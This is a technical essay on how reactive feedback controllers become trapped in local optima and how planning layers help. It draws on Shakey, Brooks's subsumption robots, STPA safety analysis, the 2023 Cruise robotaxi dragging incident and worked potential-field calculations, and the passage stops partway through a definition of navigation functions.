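# Reactive and deliberative control: how feedback-driven systems get stuck and how a planning layer corrects them

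## Reactive control, deliberative control and local optima

Reactive control and deliberative control are two ways for a machine to choose its next action. A reactive controller acts on current or very recent measurements and does not predict where a sequence of actions would lead. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off. A deliberative controller predicts the results of several possible sequences of actions, compares them and picks one, as a navigation program does before a drive. Many machines combine the two. A delivery robot may plan a route across a building and use a fast reactive routine to steer around people. The same question of what to decide immediately and what to work out first applies to software agents that run on language models.

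Reactive control relies on a feedback loop. The loop measures some quantity, called its signal, compares it with the value its designer wants, acts to shrink the difference, and measures again. The overall goal is what the whole system is meant to achieve, including safety, and is usually broader than anything a single loop can measure. Feedback has two large advantages. Each pass round the loop takes very little computation, and the loop can correct for an unforeseen disturbance because the disturbance still shows up in the next measurement. The disadvantage is that a reactive controller can get stuck.

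### A robot and a U-shaped wall

A small robot is on a flat floor, with its goal 8 metres due east. A thin U-shaped wall stands between them, with its open end facing the robot. The back of the U is 4 metres wide and 2 metres short of the goal, and its two arms extend 3 metres towards the robot. The robot moves in the direction that shortens its straight-line distance to the goal fastest. When the wall blocks that direction, the robot slides along the wall if doing so shortens the distance, and otherwise stays put.

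It drives into the U and stops at the middle of the back wall, 2 metres from the goal. A small step left, right or back would increase the distance. Such a position is a *local optimum*, a state or choice that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. When the aim is to make a quantity as small as possible, a local optimum is usually called a local minimum. The robot can reach the goal only by backing out and going round the tip of one arm, where it would be about 5.4 metres from the goal. The distance has to grow from 2 metres to 5.4 before it can fall to zero, and the rule forbids any move that increases it.

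An *equilibrium* is a state that the controlled system stays in once it gets there. The "state" is the robot's position plus anything else that determines how it will move next, such as its speed or the reading of an internal timer. Unlike a local optimum, which is a property of a quantity, an equilibrium is a property of the system's motion. The two coincide for this robot because it always moves to reduce its signal. In a robot with two loops, an equilibrium can also arise where the loops' commands cancel.

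If the robot is pushed 10 centimetres sideways along the back wall, it slides back to the middle. If a round pillar replaced the U, a robot that approached it dead centre would also stop, but the slightest push to either side would send it around the pillar to the goal. An equilibrium that attracts from some directions and repels in others is called a *saddle point*. Real motors and sensors constantly introduce small pushes, so a robot seldom stays at a saddle point for long.

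Whether the robot gets stuck also depends on where it starts. If it starts 3 metres farther north, the straight line to the goal still passes through the mouth of the U, and the robot ends against the back wall. From 4 metres north of the original start, it meets the outside of an arm, slides along it, clears the corner and reaches the goal. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system ends there. The basin for the stopping point at the back wall includes the whole inside of the U and a wedge of floor that widens to the west. A *trap* is an equilibrium or repeating cycle, away from the goal, that holds the system for a range of starting states, as the stopping point does here. Engineers can calculate the locations of some traps from the equations of the control rule.

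The loop is working correctly. The straight-line distance to the goal fell at every step, and the robot holds its final position and returns there after a push. An engineer who tested the loop alone would pass it. The problem is that the loop's signal, straight-line distance, doesn't measure how far the robot still has to drive. The robot has closed three quarters of the straight-line distance, but its shortest drive to the goal, round the tip of an arm, is still about 9.4 metres, as it was at the start.

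A robot that followed an equally simple rule, reducing its remaining driving distance at every step, would never enter the U. But finding that distance requires deliberation, because somebody or something must first search over possible routes on a map of the wall.

### Three ways of being stuck

In the simplest case, the robot stands still, as it does at the back wall. A monitor can easily detect this because the robot's speed is zero and it has not reached its goal.

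A repeating cycle is harder to detect than a permanent halt. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot backs up 2 metres and tries again after five seconds at rest. The robot reverses, drives forward, stops at the same spot, waits and reverses again. Because it spends much of its time in motion, a monitor that checks only for long halts will miss the problem. If the controller makes no random choices and the world does not change, the same state always produces the same action. Once the robot returns to an earlier state, including the timer's value, it repeats everything that followed the last time.

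A greedy step, meaning one that takes the largest immediate gain, can close off later options while the feedback signal is still improving. Suppose the floor inside the U is 10 centimetres lower than the floor outside, and the robot can drop down the step but not climb it. Crossing the edge shortens the distance to the goal, like every other movement, and the distance keeps shrinking for another 3 metres. But once the robot is down, no route to the goal exists, and even a perfect planner can't help. A robot that stands still or moves in a cycle can often recover after somebody detects the problem, because the way out is still there. With the drop, the system has to predict the problem before the robot reaches the edge.

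### Shakey and sense-plan-act

Robot builders began with deliberative control. The best-known early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot at the research institute SRI. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the technical reports from the project, which ran from 1966 to 1972. Shakey carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. The software kept a model of the robot's world in one global data structure. The programmers used simple commands, which rolled the vehicle or tilted the camera, to build larger routines such as pushing an object or going to a place. A planner called STRIPS took a task and produced a sequence of these preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). Another program, PLANEX, then ran the actions and monitored them.

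Later writers call the general scheme *sense-plan-act*. A sensing system turns raw readings into a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries the plan out. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures*, this was the dominant view of mobile robot control until the mid-1980s. Information flowed one way, from sensors to motors, and researchers put nearly all their effort into modeling and planning because they thought execution was easy.

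Gat describes two ways the scheme fails. First, the world may change while the robot is planning, so that the finished plan no longer fits (a *stale plan*). Second, a step may have an unexpected result, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in a situation they were not meant for. He says the usual sign of failure was a researcher chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

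Shakey is a poor example of the first of these failures, although accounts of the period often use it as one. It operated among blocks painted plain red, grey or white, on an unmarked floor, under lighting the researchers had arranged to remove shadows. Almost nothing moved. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, recalls that the experiments included a "gremlin" who secretly shifted a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey's larger routines also corrected errors during execution, and Nilsson counts flexible recovery from badly executed actions among the project's useful results.

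Brooks discusses three early robots: Shakey, the Stanford Cart and Hilare, a robot in Toulouse. All three were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available to their builders and worked in mostly static surroundings that people had at least partly arranged for them. They spent most of their time on perception and building the world model, and relatively little on planning, so a faster planner alone would not have made them much faster. The Cart's model also stopped matching the world as the sun and shadows moved, and the robot's estimate of its own position failed. Brooks writes that nobody ever extended these early systems to surroundings where things move about.

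### Brooks's alternative

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead proposed splitting the controller by task: one layer to avoid contact with objects, another on top of it to wander about, and another to head for distant places. Each layer ran from sensors to motors and consisted of small modules that sent one another short messages. Each module had a few internal states and rules for moving between them. A higher layer could replace messages entering a lower module, or block messages leaving it, for a set time. Brooks called this *subsumption*. The lower layer kept working, so if the higher one failed to produce a result in time, the robot still behaved sensibly at a simpler level.

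The lowest layer treated every object detected by the sonar (a range sensor that times the echo of a sound pulse) as a source of repulsion that weakened with the square of the distance. It added up the repulsions and moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate module halted the robot if something appeared directly ahead. The wandering layer supplied a new heading about every ten seconds, which the program combined with the repulsion. In several hours running on its own in a laboratory and a machine room, the robot hit nothing, fixed or moving, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

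The same paper contains an early description of a trapped reactive robot. The third layer chose a distant point and sent the robot towards it, but a sonar error sometimes placed that point behind a wall. The robot then drove up to the wall until the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancelled. It stopped there because the avoidance module ignored any movement that would take less than a second, and so issued no command. Another module in the third layer freed the robot by starting a search for a new corridor to follow if the robot had been idle for a few seconds. Because this module checked only for idleness, it would not have detected a robot that kept shuttling back and forth.

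In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) turned this engineering into an argument against internal models, with a phrase that became a slogan, "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need a copy. A copy requires a perception system that correctly describes everything around the robot, and Brooks holds that no single description suits every task. For example, a robot that has to reach some bananas needs different facts about them than one that has to judge whether they are rotten.

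Brooks's showpiece was Herbert, a robot that his colleague Jonathan Connell programmed to wander through offices and collect empty soda cans. Herbert's behaviours exchanged no messages. Once the can-finding behaviour had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped and began to search. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks argues that because the robot stored no expectation of what came next, it could take advantage of a lucky chance and respond to a change without first detecting that a plan had failed.

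Brooks concedes that nothing guarantees in advance that useful overall behaviour will emerge from simple parts, but replies that classical planners also rely on unproven rules of thumb to keep their searches short. Another of his robots, Toto, did use a map. It recorded landmarks as a network of small active processes and found its way to a chosen place by spreading a signal through the network from the goal. This is close to planning, though no part of the program ever held a complete route.

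### What Herbert could not do

Critics of subsumption acknowledged its speed and its ability to avoid collisions. Gat calls its early success in collision-free navigation dramatic and recalls its robots racing round the laboratory while sense-plan-act robots were still computing. He is much harsher about the robot Herbert, which he calls very unreliable, and says that no record exists of it ever completing a whole can-retrieval task without a fault. Brooks reports that Herbert avoided obstacles, followed walls, recognised can-like objects in real time, and used 15 behaviours for searching with the arm and grasping, but he gives no count of complete runs.

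Gat had a stake in this dispute. He worked on competing robots, Tooth and Rocky III, which fetched small objects and ran dozens of trials without failing, and he helped to develop the three-layer architecture, which connects a reactive controller to a slow planner through a middle layer. He admits that Herbert attempted a much more ambitious task than either of his robots did. He suggests that Herbert failed because subsumption offers no good way to manage complexity. Higher layers act directly on the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything above. He does not attribute the failures to local optima, so Herbert is evidence that reactive behaviours are hard to combine into a long task, and only indirect evidence about local optima.

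Gat goes further and objects to the slogan itself, because a robot can consult the world only through its sensors, and sensors fail. For example, a smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away at an angle, so that no echo returns and the robot stops detecting the wall. A purely reactive robot may then drive into it. Even without planning, a robot that remembers the wall from a moment ago can assume it is still there and avoid it.

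Brooks argued that putting a planner on top of a reactive system improves performance slightly but pushes the limits of the reasoning system only a little further off. Whether he was right depends on how much a planner can contribute before its information is out of date. Planning can keep a robot out of the U-shaped wall, but it takes time. The world changes in the meantime, and the chosen action may no longer be right when the robot carries it out.

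## Comparing what the loop measures with what the system must achieve

Before adding a planner to a reactive system, a designer needs to know where the reactive part will go wrong. To find out, the designer can write down the goal of the whole system and what each feedback loop measures, then look for situations in which acting on those measurements would not achieve the goal. For the robot at the U-shaped wall, the designer can see the problem by glancing at the floor plan. This is harder for a driverless car, which has many loops and an overall goal that includes delivering its passengers, injuring nobody and keeping out of the way of ambulances.

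### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Whether a reliable brake is safe depends on what it is fitted to and where. Stopping quickly protects a pedestrian in front of the car but endangers a cyclist close behind it. In August 2024, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, recalled up to 1,194 vehicles to replace software that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

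Traditional safety analysis identifies which parts might fail and what would follow. It can miss accidents in which every part works as specified but the combination still hurts someone. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) instead treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when the people and machines that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything broke.

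### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding such accidents on paper before they happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide for practitioners.

The analysts first list *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and *hazards*, the system states that can lead to a loss. An aircraft example published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, lists four losses: death or serious injury, unacceptable damage, financial losses from delayed operations, and lower profit because of damage to the aircraft or the airline's reputation. The list includes losses from delay, so an aircraft that never leaves the gate does not count as a success. For a robotaxi, hazards might include moving while a person is underneath it and standing still where oncoming traffic cannot avoid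 it.

They then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. The diagram includes people, so a robotaxi's would show the remote staff who can talk to the car and the company that sets its rules. Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its information about the state of what it controls. Even a very simple controller has one. The arm of Brooks's can-collecting robot began to search because the wheels had stopped, so its process model was "the wheels have stopped". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) notes that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong.

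The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. There are four ways:

1. The controller does not give the command, and that causes a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and that causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that could be safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or continues it too long.

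An entry is useful only if it includes the circumstances. "Braking to a halt on a railway crossing" is clearly unsafe, but "braking" alone can't be judged safe or unsafe.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. The process model may be wrong, feedback may be missing or late, or the decision rule may be bad even when the information is right. This step seems to be the hardest to do systematically. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA produces no probabilities, and it can only include circumstances that somebody thought of.

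### "Stop when unsure"

Many autonomous machines stop and wait when their sensor readings are unclear. This rule is reactive, and its signal is some measure of the perception software's confidence about the scene. It is usually a good rule because a stationary car does less damage than a moving one and has time to take more measurements.

Suppose the car stops on a railway crossing because steam from a drain is interfering with its sensors. Creeping forward carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per second of hitting something in the steam. Standing still for the next second carries a 1 in a million chance of a collision, because no train is near. The car needs 6 seconds to clear the track, and a train will arrive in 60 seconds.

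For almost the whole minute, standing still is a hundred times safer over the next second than moving. Moving becomes safer only when the train is about a second away, which is too late for the car to get clear. Creeping off at the start would have carried a total risk of about 6 in 10,000, while choosing the safer option for each successive second leads to a near-certain collision. Standing still is a local optimum, and it is also an equilibrium while the steam lasts, because the rule keeps the car there.

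Either the car or its designers must look more than one second ahead. The designers can do this in advance by giving the car the rule taught to learner drivers of not entering a crossing until the exit is clear. This takes little computation and needs no planner on the car, but it covers only the places the designers thought of.

Applying STPA's four questions to the command "stop and stay stopped" identifies more cases, including some where the car should have stopped but did not.

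| Type of unsafe command | "Stop and stay stopped" |
|---|---|
| Not given | A person is lying in the lane and the car drives on |
| Given | The car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, just past a bend |
| Wrong time or order | The car drives on to a railway crossing first and stops second |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car moves off with a person underneath it, or blocks a fire engine for half an hour |

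The industry's term for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue is a *minimal risk condition*. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the term is misleading because its definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. Cruise's engineers had evidently seen that where the car stops matters. They designed it to respond to a malfunction by pulling over to the side of the road if it could, avoiding intersections if it had lost part of its driving ability, and stopping in its lane only if it had lost its main driving system completely. They also designed it to pull over after a collision.

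### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The fullest public account comes from documents that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. They contain a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither firm was disinterested. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied its data, and Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman, who had no outside funding, worked from the same documents and advises readers to assume that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

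At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both set off across the intersection. On the far side, a pedestrian had stepped on to the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour (35 km/h) without braking and carried her forward on its bonnet and roof. She then fell into the Cruise car's lane.

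The Cruise car hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed. Its software had sent the first braking command a quarter of a second before the impact, and the car was still travelling at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again at 1.83 seconds to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

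Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or actuator, and no case of the software departing from its design. It traced the second movement to a wrong process model. The software chose its response to a collision partly by the point of impact on the car, which it inferred from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidars (laser range sensors) could detect little except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, which triggered a pull-over into the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

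The car was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should not have moved it any further. But the digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a place to stop.

The software never identified the person under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

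In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise states that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary, but gives no details of the change.

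### Local optimum or faulty perception

After 1.78 seconds the car was standing still, which was the best thing it could have done, but it then pulled over. This second movement was a short planned manoeuvre towards a target position, based on wrong information about where the pedestrian was. The car was neither stuck nor acting on a simple reflex, and the movement does not fit well with the idea of a machine optimising the wrong thing. A planner can act on wrong information as easily as a feedback loop can.

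An engineer can separate the two explanations by replaying the recorded data with the perception corrected and the decision rule unchanged. If the harm disappears, faulty perception was a necessary part of the cause. If the machine still does the wrong thing, the rule or its signal is at fault. According to Exponent's description of the rules, the Cruise car would have stayed where it was if it had correctly recorded a frontal collision, so the second movement counts mainly as a perception failure.

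Some perception failures are inevitable, so a second replay keeps the faulty perception and changes the rule. The software treated any struck object as a person unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large, which was already a reason for caution. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. Remote staff connected to this car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Waiting has a drawback if the remote staff are busy. Still, a rule like that would have prevented the dragging even with the side-impact error and the bad map, so the rule Cruise chose was also part of the cause.

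Earlier that year, stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman speculates that this pressure may have led Cruise to adopt the pull-over rule, so that cars would clear the road quickly. If so, the rule addressed the tendency of "stop when unsure" to leave cars stuck, but it created a new danger. Koopman cites no Cruise design document to support this explanation.

The seconds before the impact are a better example of how the signal can differ from the goal. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was walking through its lane. Its perception system was working: it had identified and tracked both her and the Nissan, and it correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. Nearly five seconds before the car hit her, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. According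 to Exponent, the planning software checked whether either path would cross the car's own and did not consider that the two might collide with each other. Correcting the perception would not have helped, because the signal covered only conflicts with the car's own path, while the goal was that nobody gets hurt.

Speeding up was also a greedy step that closed off later options, because a faster car needs more room to stop. It is uncertain how much difference a slower approach would have made. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented contact only if it had begun by the time she landed in the lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car could still physically have stopped in time, and that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

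Both replays depend on the machine's internal log, because video shows what the car did but not what information it acted on. Exponent had the log, but the public version of its analysis has whole pages blacked out, so outsiders can check the sequence of events much more easily than the decision rules.

### Safety and liveness

*Safety* means that nothing bad happens, and *liveness* means that something good eventually happens. The robot at the back of the U is safe, because it hits nothing, but it isn't live, because it never reaches its goal. *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* stresses that evidence for one property is not evidence for the other. Its authors, Harper and Winfield, wanted to make controllers in the style of Brooks's subsumption architecture fit for uses such as flight control, where a regulator demands proof.

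Harper and Winfield express both liveness and safety in terms of stability. An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if every path that starts close enough to it stays nearby and eventually converges on it. The usual way to prove this is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else nearby, and falling along every path. V is like height in a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. They equate liveness with asymptotic stability at the goal, and safety with instability at every hazardous state, so that the system always moves away from hazards.

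The ordinary test is too strict for an aircraft, whose momentum may carry it further from level flight before the controls can bring it back. Harper and Winfield therefore prove a version that lets V rise for a while, provided the rise is slowing. If V starts at V₀, rises no faster than a, and the rise slows at a rate of at least b, then V never exceeds

V₀ + a² / 2b.

For example, with V₀ = 4, a = 2 and b = 1, the limit is 6. This extension does not help the robot in the U. The robot is at rest, so its distance would have to start rising for it to get out, and the theorem covers only a rise that is already slowing down.

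The definition of liveness works well, but the definition of safety is too weak. A robot that rolls over the top of a staircase satisfies it, because the robot is moving away from the edge on the far side. A saddle point is also unstable, yet some paths lead straight to it. A designer needs a guarantee that no path from a permitted starting state ever enters the hazardous region, which mathematical safety filters aim to provide.

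Harper and Winfield tested only liveness and left safety for later work. Their simulated aircraft had to reach straight and level flight at 67 metres per second. From various starting attitudes, it settled into a small region around level flight rather than exactly on it, because the behaviours disturbed one another. They acknowledge that their design procedure checks stability only at a finite grid of states, which is not strictly a proof, and that the simulated actuators responded instantly.

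When a machine's surroundings are changing, a failure of liveness can become a failure of safety. At the railway crossing, a car that makes no progress is still on the track when the train comes. People often defend "stop when unsure" as giving up some liveness to gain safety, but that trade can fail, so a designer has to check each loop for both.

The table below applies that check to the examples so far and leaves a row for the reader's own system. The last column should name a particular place and moment. If nothing comes to mind, STPA's four questions are a good way to find an entry.

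| Loop | Signal | Overall goal | Situation in which they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the goal | Straight-line distance | Arrive | A U-shaped wall lies across the direct line |
| Stop when unsure | Confidence in what the sensors show | Finish the journey without harm to anyone | The car stops on a railway crossing |
| Check for conflicts | Other road users' paths crossing the car's own | Nobody gets hurt | Two others are about to collide in the next lane |
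| Pull over after a collision | Position relative to the outermost lane | Prevent further injury and clear the road | A person is under the car |
| … | … | … | … |

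## Finding the traps in a goal-seeking feedback law

An engineer who has a feedback law as a formula can calculate where it will trap the robot. Setting the commanded motion to zero gives the places where the robot can come to rest, and a second calculation separates the traps from the saddle points. Potential fields are a good first example because their formulas are short and their traps are well known.

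### Attraction and repulsion

A *potential field* is a control rule that treats the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. Khatib developed it for robot arms at Stanford and described it in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). Until then, collision avoidance had been left to planning, which was generally several orders of magnitude slower than an arm could respond. Khatib moved it into the fast control loop. His program ran on two minicomputers, sent commands to an industrial arm 225 times a second, and steered it around moving obstacles that a vision system detected.

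The designer gives every position a number, the *potential*, which works like height in a landscape. The attractive part is a bowl with the goal at the bottom:

U_att = ½ k r²

Here r is the distance to the goal and k sets the strength of the pull. The repulsive part is a steep bank around each obstacle:

U_rep = ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 if ρ > ρ₀

Here ρ is the distance from the robot to the nearest point of the obstacle, and η sets the strength of the push. The obstacle has no effect beyond the distance ρ₀. Its potential rises without limit at its surface, so a robot that only moves downhill in potential can't touch it. Khatib notes that the choice of ρ₀ depends on how fast the robot moves and how quickly it can slow down. With several obstacles, the designer adds up their potentials.

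The force on the robot is the negative gradient of the total potential, so it points in the direction of steepest descent and its magnitude equals the slope. The goal pulls the robot with a force kr, and the obstacle pushes it away from the obstacle's nearest point with a force η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ². The robot calculates both forces without searching, using only its position relative to the goal and the distance and direction of nearby obstacles.

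Khatib warned that in cluttered surroundings the summed potential can have local minima away from the goal. He wrote that special procedures could get the robot out of some of them, but that complex tasks would remain difficult because the method has only a "local perspective" of the surroundings. He did not offer the method as a replacement for planning.

### The same stopping point behind a disc and a wall

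Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), with distances in metres, and k = 1, η = 12 and ρ₀ = 2. The robot approaches from the east along the x-axis, and a disc of radius 1 centred at (4, 0) blocks its way. The disc's eastern edge is at x = 5.

The first step is to find where the net force is zero. On the axis behind the disc, the goal pulls west with force x and the disc pushes east with force 12(1/ρ − ½)/ρ², where ρ = x − 5. At x = 6, the pull is 6 and, since ρ = 1, the push is 12 × ½ = 6, so the forces cancel at (6, 0). They can't cancel anywhere else on this side, because the pull grows with x while the push shrinks.

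The second step is to check whether (6, 0) is a local minimum of the potential, using its second derivatives, or curvatures. Where the curvature in a direction is positive, the potential rises on both sides, so the robot returns after a push in that direction. A negative curvature means that the potential falls on both sides. Along the x-axis, the attraction contributes 1 and the repulsion contributes 12(3/ρ⁴ − 1/ρ³) = 24. The total is 25, so the robot returns after a push towards or away from the disc.

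If the robot moves sideways by a small distance s, its distance from the disc's centre increases from 2 to √(4 + s²), a gain of about s²/4. The push there is 6, so the repulsive potential falls by about 6 × s²/4 = 1.5s², while the attractive potential rises by 0.5s². The total falls by about s², which corresponds to a curvature of −2. With one positive curvature and one negative, (6, 0) is a saddle point. If the robot's velocity in metres per second equals the force, a small sideways error grows in proportion to e²ᵗ, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes 10 centimetres in about 2.3 seconds. The robot then passes round the disc.

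If a flat wall filling x from 4 to 5 and y from −3 to 3 replaces the disc, nothing changes on the axis, because the wall's far face is also at x = 5. The forces still cancel at (6, 0), and the curvature along the axis is still 25. But a small sideways step of length s no longer takes the robot farther from the obstacle, so the repulsive potential stays the same while the attractive potential rises by 0.5s². The sideways curvature is therefore 1. Both curvatures are positive, so the robot returns to (6, 0) after a small push in any direction, which makes that point a trap.

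| Obstacle | Forces cancel at | Curvature along the axis | Curvature across it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | (6, 0) | 25 | −2 | Saddle point |
| Flat wall | (6, 0) | 25 | 1 | Trap |

In both cases the mixed second derivative is zero because the layout is symmetrical about the axis. Without that symmetry, the engineer has to calculate the eigenvalues of the full matrix of second derivatives and check their signs instead. If an eigenvalue is zero, the test is inconclusive.

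The basin of attraction is the region behind the wall between two lines that run east from the goal through the wall's far corners, (5, 3) and (5, −3). Every robot that starts in this region ends at (6, 0). Ten metres east of the goal, the basin is 12 metres wide. With the disc, only robots that start exactly on the axis behind it fail to reach the goal.

Retuning the gains does not remove the trap at the wall. A stronger push moves the stopping point east and a stronger pull moves it west, but a sideways step still leaves the robot at the same distance from the flat face. For a single obstacle, a stopping point can be classified by comparing the line of constant distance from the obstacle with a circle centred on the goal, both drawn through that point. The point is a saddle if the line bends more sharply than the circle, as it does around the disc, and a trap if the line is flatter. The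 gains do not appear in this comparison because the two forces are equal in strength at the stopping point.

### CARMEL and the closed doorway

Koren and Borenstein built a potential-field controller for a real robot and concluded, in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991), that its faults came from the method rather than the implementation. Their robot, CARMEL, was a 125-kilogram wheeled platform at the University of Michigan with a ring of 24 sonar sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Its software divided the floor into 10-centimetre cells and stored a confidence value for whether each one held an obstacle. Each cell in a 33-by-33 window around the robot repelled it with a force proportional to that value and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The goal pulled with a constant force, and the direction of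 the total force set the steering.

Koren and Borenstein list four faults: traps, closed passages, oscillation beside obstacles and oscillation in narrow corridors. Delay in the loop makes the oscillations worse. The evidence for the four faults is uneven. The runs they show concern calibration and oscillation, and to make them repeatable they switched off the sonar and entered the obstacles into the grid by hand. They cite earlier work on traps, with a U-shaped dead end as an example, and draw a force diagram for closed passages. They call the trap behaviour "cyclic", presumably because a robot that uses the force only for steering tends to circle the stopping point instead of resting on it.

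The same potential produces the closed passage. Two round posts of radius 1 metre, centred at (6, 1.6) and (6, −1.6), leave a doorway 1.2 metres wide, and the robot is treated as a point. At (7.2, 0) the robot is 1 metre from each post, so each pushes it with a force of 6. The sideways parts of these pushes cancel, and the eastward parts, 3.6 each, add up to 7.2, which balances the pull of the goal. The curvatures of the potential there are both positive, 14.44 along the axis and 29.56 across it, so the robot stops permanently 1.2 metres short of the line between the posts' centres.

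Either post alone would have produced only a saddle. With two, the sideways instability that would carry the robot round one post pushes it towards the other, and the check for single obstacles no longer applies. Tuning can help here, unlike at the flat wall. Multiplying the attraction by about two and a half would pull the robot through, and reducing ρ₀ below 0.6 metres would leave a strip down the middle that neither post affects. But stronger attraction brings the robot closer to every obstacle it passes, and a smaller ρ₀ gives it less room to brake.

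Koren and Borenstein first tried rules of thumb for escaping traps, but these tended to produce roundabout routes, so they switched to calling a global planner when the robot detected a trap. They eventually abandoned potential fields, mainly because of the oscillations. They complained that most researchers worked only in simulation, or with robots too slow to reveal the problem.

### Why some starting point must fail

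Even the disc left a line of starting points from which the robot never arrives, and no continuous, time-invariant feedback law could have removed all of them. Continuous means that nearby positions get nearly the same command, and time-invariant means that a given position always gets the same command. If the floor has a hole in it, such as one made by a pillar, any such law with a stable goal has at least one starting point that does not lead to the goal.

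To see why, suppose that a law worked from every starting point. Imagine a closed ring of robots around the pillar, packed without gaps and able to pass through one another, all following that law. Because the law is continuous, neighbouring robots stay together, so the ring can stretch and bend but not break. Every robot eventually settles at the goal, so at some moment the whole ring lies within a small patch of floor around the goal, clear of the pillar. To get there, the ring would have to come off the pillar without breaking or passing through it, which is as impossible as removing a rubber band from a floor-to-ceiling post without cutting it.

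Sontag's survey of feedback theory, *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the result with a dog on one side of an obstacle and a cat on the other. There must be a line on the floor where the dog's choice jumps from going left to going right. Sontag treats this as a case of a theorem by John Milnor, which implies that the set of starting points from which a continuous law reaches a stable goal has no holes. The floor around the obstacle has a hole, so a continuous law can't reach a stable goal from every point on it.

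The theorem implies that at least one starting point must fail, but not how many do. For the disc, the failing points form a line, which has no area. The wall makes a wedge of floor fail, and topology does not require a region that large. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987) argues that a potential with a single minimum should exist for any bounded flat region with fixed obstacles. The trap behind the wall therefore comes from the choice of potential, and a different potential can remove it.

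A designer can also escape the theorem's limit by giving up one of its conditions. For example, the robot could go left if it is north of the axis and right otherwise. But close to the axis, sensor noise may keep reversing the choice while the robot heads straight for the obstacle. Storing the decision and keeping to it for a while is safer. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) adds a stored mode to the controller's state, so two robots at the same position can move differently if their modes differ. The paper proves that a robot with this controller reaches the goal from every permitted start.

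Making the law vary with time does not solve the pillar problem, because the ring argument still applies. Time-varying laws can overcome a different obstruction, which Sontag illustrates with a shopping cart on an empty floor. The cart can't roll sideways, so it must first turn one way or the other to reach a point directly beside it.

### Navigation functions

Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, accepted that a few starts must fail and looked for potentials with no traps. They called such a potential a *navigation function* and required four properties:

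1. It is smooth. They asked for a single formula over the whole space, with no logical branches.
2. Its only minimum is at the goal.
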